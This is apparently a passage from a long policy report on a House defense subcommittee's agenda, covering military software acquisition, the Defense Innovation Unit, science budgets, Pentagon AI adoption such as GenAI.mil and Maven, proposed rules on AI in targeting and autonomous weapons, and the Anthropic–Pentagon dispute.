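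The committee adopted the review in a package of amendments on the subcommittee's subjects. The House Armed Services Committee's list of that package includes an amendment by Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, on making communications systems resistant to jamming. It also includes four amendments by Bacon, none of them about electronic warfare.

Jamming also affects what the military buys from commercial companies. At the subcommittee's hearing on May 14, 2026, Eugene Vindman asked Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), how serious a threat it was to radio-controlled drones. West replied that five Ukrainian companies had taken part in a recent DIU competition with more than 300 flights. The winner steered its drone through a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect (Rev transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*).

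### How a small company sells software to the military

Bacon's third priority was to buy commercial software faster. He told The Record that the Defense Department was ahead of private industry in technology for most of its history but is now behind. Companies don't want to wait three years to be paid, and the military can't wait that long for the product.

A company with 30 employees that sells stock-tracking software to retailers might want to sell it to the Army, which has a use for it. At the May hearing, Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, complained that troops track inventory in Excel while big retailers know where every toothbrush is.

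Under the conventional contracting process, officials first write a detailed requirement and then look for a builder, which can take years. DIU instead publishes a problem, invites companies to propose existing products, and signs a flexible agreement with the winner. West said this gets a product from solicitation to first use in months, and that DIU had run about 20 such competitions so far in 2026. Companies still have to hear about the competitions. AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note* records that Section 913 of the FY26 law lets DIU set up regional outreach centers. DIU already had local hubs, and West credited the one that opened in Minnesota in December 2025 with 16 additional responses to DIU's competitions.

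To run on a military network, software needs an **authority to operate**, which certifies that it is secure enough for that particular network. Approval on one network does not automatically carry over to another, so the company may have to repeat much of the process for each new customer. The three defense bills do less about this step than about the others. The FY27 print has a framework for approving AI systems quickly, but it would not help a stock-tracking program that uses no AI.

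If the Army's stock levels are secret, a company whose engineers work with them needs a secure room and a classified network connection, and few small firms can afford their own. Section 874 of the FY25 defense authorization act created a pilot program to give small businesses and universities easier access to shared commercial facilities, according to Reed Smith's *Navigating the FY 2025 NDAA*. *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes draft legislation for the same idea.

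Bacon probably did not originate the pilot. NDIA, a defense industry association, traces it to section 865 of the House bill and section 1547 of the Senate bill. Section 865 falls in the part of the House bill on acquisition policy, which the full committee handles. The subcommittee has followed up on the pilot, though, and in May 2026 Jeff Crank, a Colorado Republican, asked how the department was choosing locations. West said DIU first checks whether an area is a "desert" with no secure facility nearby, then looks at how many companies would use one and how well funded they are. He expected quick progress, but officials were still evaluating sites 17 months after the pilot became law.

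The Army will want evidence that the software works under military conditions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the subcommittee that new companies get stuck at qualification and testing and struggle to get time on test ranges. The FY26 law established an alternative testing pathway for new capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. The FY27 print would create a central record of test sites across the country, including ones the department doesn't run, and authorize regional testing hubs. Both would help a drone maker more than a software company, which mainly needs realistic data and soldiers willing to try the product.

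West said DIU would start offering companies secure facilities, network approval and probably some range access as a single service. If the service works, it could help the stock-tracking company more than any of these provisions, because the company would no longer have to find the right office for each step.

The company now has a working, approved and tested product, and it is most likely to fail at this stage because it needs a place in a service's budget. DIU pays for prototypes, but to buy the software for every depot, the Army needs money in its own budget, which it plans long before the fiscal year begins. Michael faced the same lag when he gained authority over the services' technology spending through the FY26 law in December 2025, too late to affect their FY27 requests. A startup could run out of cash during such a delay even though its customer wants the product.

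### DIU and the valley of death

This last gap is known as the valley of death. Finstad asked West how DIU planned to bridge it. West, who had been in the job for seven weeks, admitted that the unit had to do better at making sure its prototypes "have a home and some budget behind them." He also thought DIU should tell companies early when a product doesn't suit any of the services, since a quick refusal harms a small firm less than a year of encouraging meetings.

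The FY27 print would amend DIU's authorities to require more formal collaboration with the military services. Bacon singled this out in his markup remarks as a step toward bridging the valley of death. The requirement makes sense because a service that helps choose a prototype has more reason to budget for it. But collaboration doesn't guarantee funding, because a service under pressure can still spend its money on something else.

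Two other tools offer companies money. A fund called APFIT buys proven technology before a service can pay for it through its regular budget. It delivered more than $800 million to 32 projects in a year, or about $25 million each, according to *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026). The other tool is the advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy if a company produces something that works. West's example was Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion program in which 23 of the 25 finalists were startups or new to military work. He said a steady promise of money let these companies plan their products, and Michael added that multiyear commitments help them keep attracting investment. Either tool would help the stock-tracking company, but neither came from the FY27 print.

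The print also has to fit a DIU that has changed since Gallagher's time. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth placed it under Michael's direction, less than three years after Austin had made it report directly to the secretary. When Rich McCormick asked how the change had affected the unit, West said it had kept its operational independence and had not slowed down. He was speaking with his new superior beside him, so the number of prototypes the services go on to buy would be a better measure of the effect.

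### Who wrote the reforms, and the case against them

In January 2025 Bacon wanted an acquisition system built for commercial technology. Congress moved toward one in the FY26 law, but most of the credit belongs to the full committee's leaders, Rogers and Smith. They had introduced H.R. 3838, the SPEED Act, to speed up procurement, and it became the core of the final law, according to committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

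The subcommittee's part was narrower. Its FY26 print gave the under secretary for research and engineering more room to develop prototypes and promoted digital testing methods. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, and Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat on the subcommittee, also claimed credit. They collected proposals from industry and universities for the FY27 bill and announced their successes in *Wittman, Ryan Deliver Key Defense Modernization Caucus Wins in FY27 NDAA*, published by Wittman's office.

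Faster buying carries risks. Many slow steps exist because the military once overpaid for something or bought equipment that failed. With shorter testing, the military could accept a product that a full test would have ruled out. Advance commitments tie up public money before anyone knows whether a company can deliver. Officials' personal stakes in the outcome also matter more when they choose suppliers quickly. Khanna spent his questions in May on Michael's former shareholding in an AI contractor. Michael said he had recused himself, and Khanna accepted the answer. Roll Call reported that acquisition was also among the subjects of the heated debates at the June 2026 markup.

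Michael and West argued that their methods have their own checks. Military operators design the drone competitions and fly the entries themselves, often after two hours of preparation. Michael said new contracts for low-cost munitions set a fixed price, so the companies pay for any overruns. Under an advance commitment, the companies would be paid only if the product worked.

Those are good answers for cheap drones, which the military can test by the hundred and replace if they perform poorly. They are less convincing for software. Once every depot keeps its records in one company's program, switching is expensive, and the first fixed price is a poor guide to the price at renewal. Competition for the first contract does little to protect the government from this unless it can move its data elsewhere.

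The Senate Armed Services Committee's FY27 bill has accountability measures to make the department carry out the FY26 reforms. That suggests the senators think the main purchasing laws are already in place. Khanna had wondered in March 2024 whether they were.

### Science budgets, biotechnology and quantum computing

Commercial companies won't do all the research the military needs, and the services pay for much of the early science themselves. At the May 2026 hearing, Bacon asked Michael about a significant cut to the services' science and technology programs in the FY27 budget. Michael said his own office had requested increases almost across the board. He was reviewing the services' spending for gaps and duplication, he said, but had gained the authority too late to change their FY27 requests. Bacon asked him to report back on the effects of the cuts. When McCormick asked why the Navy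 was eliminating its University Research Initiative, Michael didn't know the program.

Section 211 of the FY27 print responds to this problem. The under secretary would review and certify science and technology budgets, and could set and enforce minimum funding levels. The committee's bill authorizes $25.86 billion for science and technology, about 12% of its research, development and testing total. But Section 211 depends heavily on one official, and an under secretary who agreed with the cuts could certify them.

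The link between a hearing and a result is clearer in biotechnology. In April 2025 the subcommittee held a hearing on the final report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up to study the field. That summer Bacon's FY26 print included several of the commission's recommendations, and the final law created a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon. Bacon shares the credit with Houlahan, who also worked to get the recommendations into the law.

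She checked on progress in May 2026. Michael had appointed a head for the office and sent a draft charter to congressional staff for comment. But he did not know the status of the ethical guidelines on biotechnology that section 247 of the same law requires, or who was leading that work.

The FY27 print would require a policy for how the department develops and buys quantum computers. The policy would have to use lessons from the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, in which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA examines companies' claims that they can build a useful quantum computer. Bacon counts the provision among his own and has a separate bill on the subject, the Quantum Benchmark Act. The subcommittee was interested in the subject before he had influence on its bills, since the House Armed Services Committee (2024) print for FY25 already had a section on quantum information science.

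The provision would guard against the military committing to a quantum computer design before anyone has shown that it will be useful. Bacon usually complains about a different mistake, which is waiting too long to buy commercial software that already works. Michael's testimony suggests there is time to be careful, since he gave priority to quantum sensors and atomic clocks, which could help forces navigate without GPS, and described quantum computing as research.

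## AI adoption and autonomous weapons

Bacon promised to advance AI when he became chair in May 2024, but left it out of the three priorities he named in January 2025. By May 2026, three of the six sections on cyberspace in his FY27 print dealt with AI. In the meantime, the military had given more than a million people access to commercial AI models and had used AI to help plan strikes in a war with Iran.

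In 2025 AI still shared a hearing with information technology, the one on May 8 at which Katie Arrington testified.

That July, Bacon joined a bipartisan group of House members who wrote to Elon Musk to ask how Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, had come to post antisemitic messages on the social network X. The letter was not subcommittee business, since the subcommittee has no authority over social media. But the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract that summer to put Grok on its own AI systems, which made the chatbot's reliability a military concern as well.

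### The Pentagon's account of its AI

At the hearing on May 14, 2026, Emil Michael testified alongside Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office (the CDAO). The office now reports to Michael.

Michael talked mostly about GenAI.mil, a platform that gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. According to Rev's transcript, he said 1.4 million of the department's three million people had used it in five months. Before that, he said, only 80,000 people in the department used AI. Users had entered 69 million prompts and built 100,000 agents, or AI programs that carry out tasks for them. That is about 50 prompts per user, so many people have probably tried the platform without relying on it much.

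Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, gave lower figures of 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, perhaps because his office compiled them earlier. The office had trained more than 30,000 people, or roughly one user in 40.

Stanley also said two of his office's systems had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. One of them, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a 2017 project that used AI to search drone footage, which analysts had been watching for 16 hours a day. Maven is now command software that puts intelligence and several AI tools on one screen. It has over 50,000 users, and Stanley said every combatant command uses it.

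The strike figure works out at one target about every four minutes. It shows how fast the campaign moved, but not how much of the speed came from AI or how often the software was wrong. Stanley did not say how many suggested targets people had rejected. He told the subcommittee that work that once took days now takes seconds. He makes a similar claim in his written statement, but adds that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. These may be different steps. The difference matters because a person could check a target during a step that takes hours, but probably not during one that takes seconds.

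Similarly, Stanley testified that his office could award a contract in as little as six days, but his written statement put the figure at 45 days.

### What members asked

Bacon's own question about AI was friendly. He asked each witness to name an area or two where they had directly improved combat capability, and Stanley named Maven. Bacon's other questions were about science budgets. He closed by telling the witnesses they were credible and had bipartisan support.

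John McGuire, a Virginia Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether a single language model could meet every user's needs. Stanley said it could not, and that his office was trying to offer a range of models on secret and top-secret networks as well. McGuire then asked how Congress could cut red tape, but his time ran out before Stanley could answer.

Khanna asked Michael about his former shares in xAI. Michael had disclosed the stock in March 2025 and sold it in early 2026 for what he said was about a fivefold gain. He said a previous CDAO head had signed the xAI contract before the office came under him. When it did, in the fall of 2025, he recused himself from all xAI matters until he had sold the stock. Khanna asked why he had not made the recusal public. Michael replied that he had submitted his original ethics filing before he was responsible for the office, and that he had gone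 to the department's ethics officials as soon as that changed.

If Michael's answers are accurate, they settle the question of the old contract. But he had also said that the department had signed agreements with "virtually all" leading American AI companies to put their models on classified systems, and that it had done so in the previous few weeks, after the sale. Khanna didn't ask whether xAI was one of those companies. Bacon, who had signed the letter about Grok ten months earlier, didn't ask how the model was performing.

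Eugene Vindman brought up an article in which retired general David Petraeus argued that the military was buying drones without working out how autonomous formations should fight or who should command them. Owen West of DIU agreed that the services needed a joint doctrine and said one was on the way. He added that the department's request of about $54 billion for autonomous systems included money for doctrine and schools.

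The hardest questions about weapons came from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who doesn't sit on the subcommittee and had asked to join for the day. She pointed out that the department's main policy on autonomous weapons covers individual weapon systems. Maven is used earlier, to help identify possible targets, and it can influence who is killed even though a person makes the final decision. She asked which policy kept people responsible at that stage.

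Stanley answered that long-standing rules on lethal force applied regardless of the technology, and that the department treated AI like any other tool. He deferred to the Pentagon's policy office for details. He did the same when Jacobs asked about harm to civilians, though he said his staff considered that risk every day. Michael said he was not involved in any change to the policy but would not promise that it would stay the same.

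Members did not ask for Maven's error rate, which would have been the obvious test of Stanley's main claim. Nobody mentioned surveillance or the department's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which was in court at the time.

### Letting models in and keeping others out

The FY26 law had already required a department-wide policy and a security framework for AI. It also let the defense secretary set up AI institutes at universities and military colleges. By June 2026 Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, was seeking a report on the institutes because the department had not explained how it would create them.

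Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's FY27 print, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the CDAO create a framework for adding new AI systems to the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The office would standardize how it brings in vendors, test models by attacking them, and keep a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. It could also reuse earlier security approvals.

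The 30 days are a goal, not a deadline, and the section keeps all existing testing requirements in force. If proper testing takes 60 days, the department must take 60 days. But officials would mostly feel pressure to move quickly, because the CDAO would have to report every year on its progress toward the 30-day goal and the section requires no similar report on test results.

The framework would clearly apply to GenAI.mil. It might also apply to Maven, because it covers any centrally managed platform that serves many parts of the department. If so, a model could be in use in software that helps plan strikes about a month after its public release.

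Section 1501, the main check on this, would set up a program for reporting AI failures, modeled on existing safety reporting systems. Reportable incidents would include unintended harm, a system operating outside its approved limits, a serious loss of performance, and near misses. Troops and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before using the system again. Congress would get an unclassified report each year through 2031, with an optional classified annex.

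Three Democrats offered additions to the program. Jacobs wanted it to look for failures in the way people and machines work together. Khanna's addition covered incidents that raised concerns about whether people can control a system, and George Whitesides's covered incidents that killed or injured service members.

Bacon's own AI amendment concerned Section 1532 of the FY26 law, which restricts the military's use of AI from companies tied to adversaries, most prominently the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The amendment's text, published by the House Armed Services Committee, would give the secretary 30 days from the FY27 act's enactment to issue guidance on identifying such companies and removing their AI. It would also change an "if" in the current law so that a related restriction would begin 90 days after its trigger. The new deadlines suggest that Bacon thought the department was moving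 too slowly. The committee adopted the package containing his amendment and the three Democrats' additions.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

The policy Jacobs asked about is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that the weapons undergo rigorous testing. Senior officials must also review weapons designed to operate without human supervision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase about human judgment has never been clearly defined.

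Section 1513 of the print would give the secretary a year to revise the directive and related policies. The main change would extend the rules to AI that supports or influences decisions about force, including software for planning operations, developing targets, choosing munitions and recommending attacks. This is very close to the gap Jacobs described a week or so before the committee released the print, though the timing makes it unlikely that her questions led to the section.

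In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described a "big change" in how planners use software. They used to ask it how to destroy a chosen target, he said, and now they also ask it what to attack and with which weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own rules, which differ from the House's mainly in how much they leave to the Pentagon.

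| | Directive 3000.09 today | House, Section 1513 | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Senior review of weapons that operate without supervision | Requirements that vary by category of system, with a fast route for updated software | Existing review becomes law |
| Testing | Rigorous testing and evaluation | In proportion to the risk of the mission | Criteria in law, with realistic tests against an adapting enemy |
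| Human involvement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules for intervening and overriding | Supervision, a means of stopping the system, and manual control as a fail-safe |

The House section lists the subjects the secretary must address but leaves most of the decisions to him. It would not require a person to approve each strike. A new policy could be looser than the current directive and still comply, as long as it covered every subject on the list. The section also allows operations to continue while the department writes the new rules.

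Jacobs tried to tighten this with two amendments. One would preserve commanders' existing responsibility for the use of force and require procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends it. The other would have the department train people to rely on AI only as far as its performance justifies.

Section 1513 remained in the bill the full committee approved in June, according to Miller. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats blocked the Senate version in July over the Iran war. Any final wording depends on negotiations between the two chambers.

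### The dispute with Anthropic

A separate dispute over the same questions began in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the military could use it for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, its main competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

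Anthropic sued in March. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

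According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), the order permanently blocks the designation, as well as instructions for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and for contractors to stop unrelated business with it. The ruling doesn't require the military to buy anything, and the Pentagon can still decide that Anthropic's terms make Claude unsuitable. When Lin ruled, observers expected the government to fight the decision, and a narrower case was pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

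Lin ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses certain uses of its product. She did not decide whether the military may use AI for the purposes Anthropic objected to, or who should set the limits. It is reasonable to argue that elected officials should set them, rather than a company through its terms of sale, but that argument is much stronger if elected officials have set some. As long as the main rule is a directive the secretary can rewrite, a supplier that wants a firm limit has to put it in a contract.

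Bacon did not raise the dispute on May 14 or say how much control people should keep over weapons. His print requires a policy on human involvement but leaves most of the content to the secretary, so it doesn't show his position either.

### Faster adoption or limits in law

The argument for adopting AI quickly starts with foreign threats. Bacon opened the May hearing by warning that America's opponents were determined to use new technology to erode its military dominance. McGuire said that in Ukraine software changes daily and sometimes hourly. Rich McCormick added that the obstacle to progress is usually the government. If that's right, a rule that delays a useful model by six months does harm in combat, even though nobody can identify the person the model would have saved.

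Supporters of faster adoption also say that human performance is a poor standard to protect, because an analyst in the 15th hour of watching drone video misses things. Stanley told Jacobs that AI and humans both make mistakes on their own, and that combining them produces better decisions and less unintended damage. That's plausible, but the department could measure it, and he offered no measurements.

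The members who want limits in law are mostly Democrats. Besides Jacobs, they include Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose bill became the basis for the Senate committee's text. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Its Republican majority accepted the language in the draft, so the division is less partisan than the list of sponsors suggests.

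Their case for a statute is partly that it would last. Michael's honest answer to Jacobs was a good argument for one, because if officials expect the policy to keep changing, Congress has to write into law anything it wants to stay fixed. The Senate committee's text is firmest on nuclear weapons, where it would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too. According to the Arms Control Association, the text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic bills, which leaves open one of the two issues in the Anthropic dispute.

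Clark noted that a conventional planning staff brings together people with many kinds of expertise, who can challenge each other's reasoning. An AI system may weigh the same factors, but a commander has almost no way of seeing how it did so. This weakens Stanley's answer that existing rules on the use of force are enough. Those rules make the commander responsible, but they depend on somebody on the staff being able to explain why a target is on the list.

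Detailed statutes do become outdated. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, thinks that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he worries that Congress won't loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. War on the Rocks describes the House as generally friendlier to industry and innovation and the Senate as sometimes more rigid, and the two AI texts fit that pattern.

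Bender's worry applies more to rules such as a required test procedure, which could be out of date within a year. The Senate text would require that operators be able to stop a weapon and that the military keep a record of why it chose a target, and those requirements should stay relevant much longer. The bill text would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office by two thirds.
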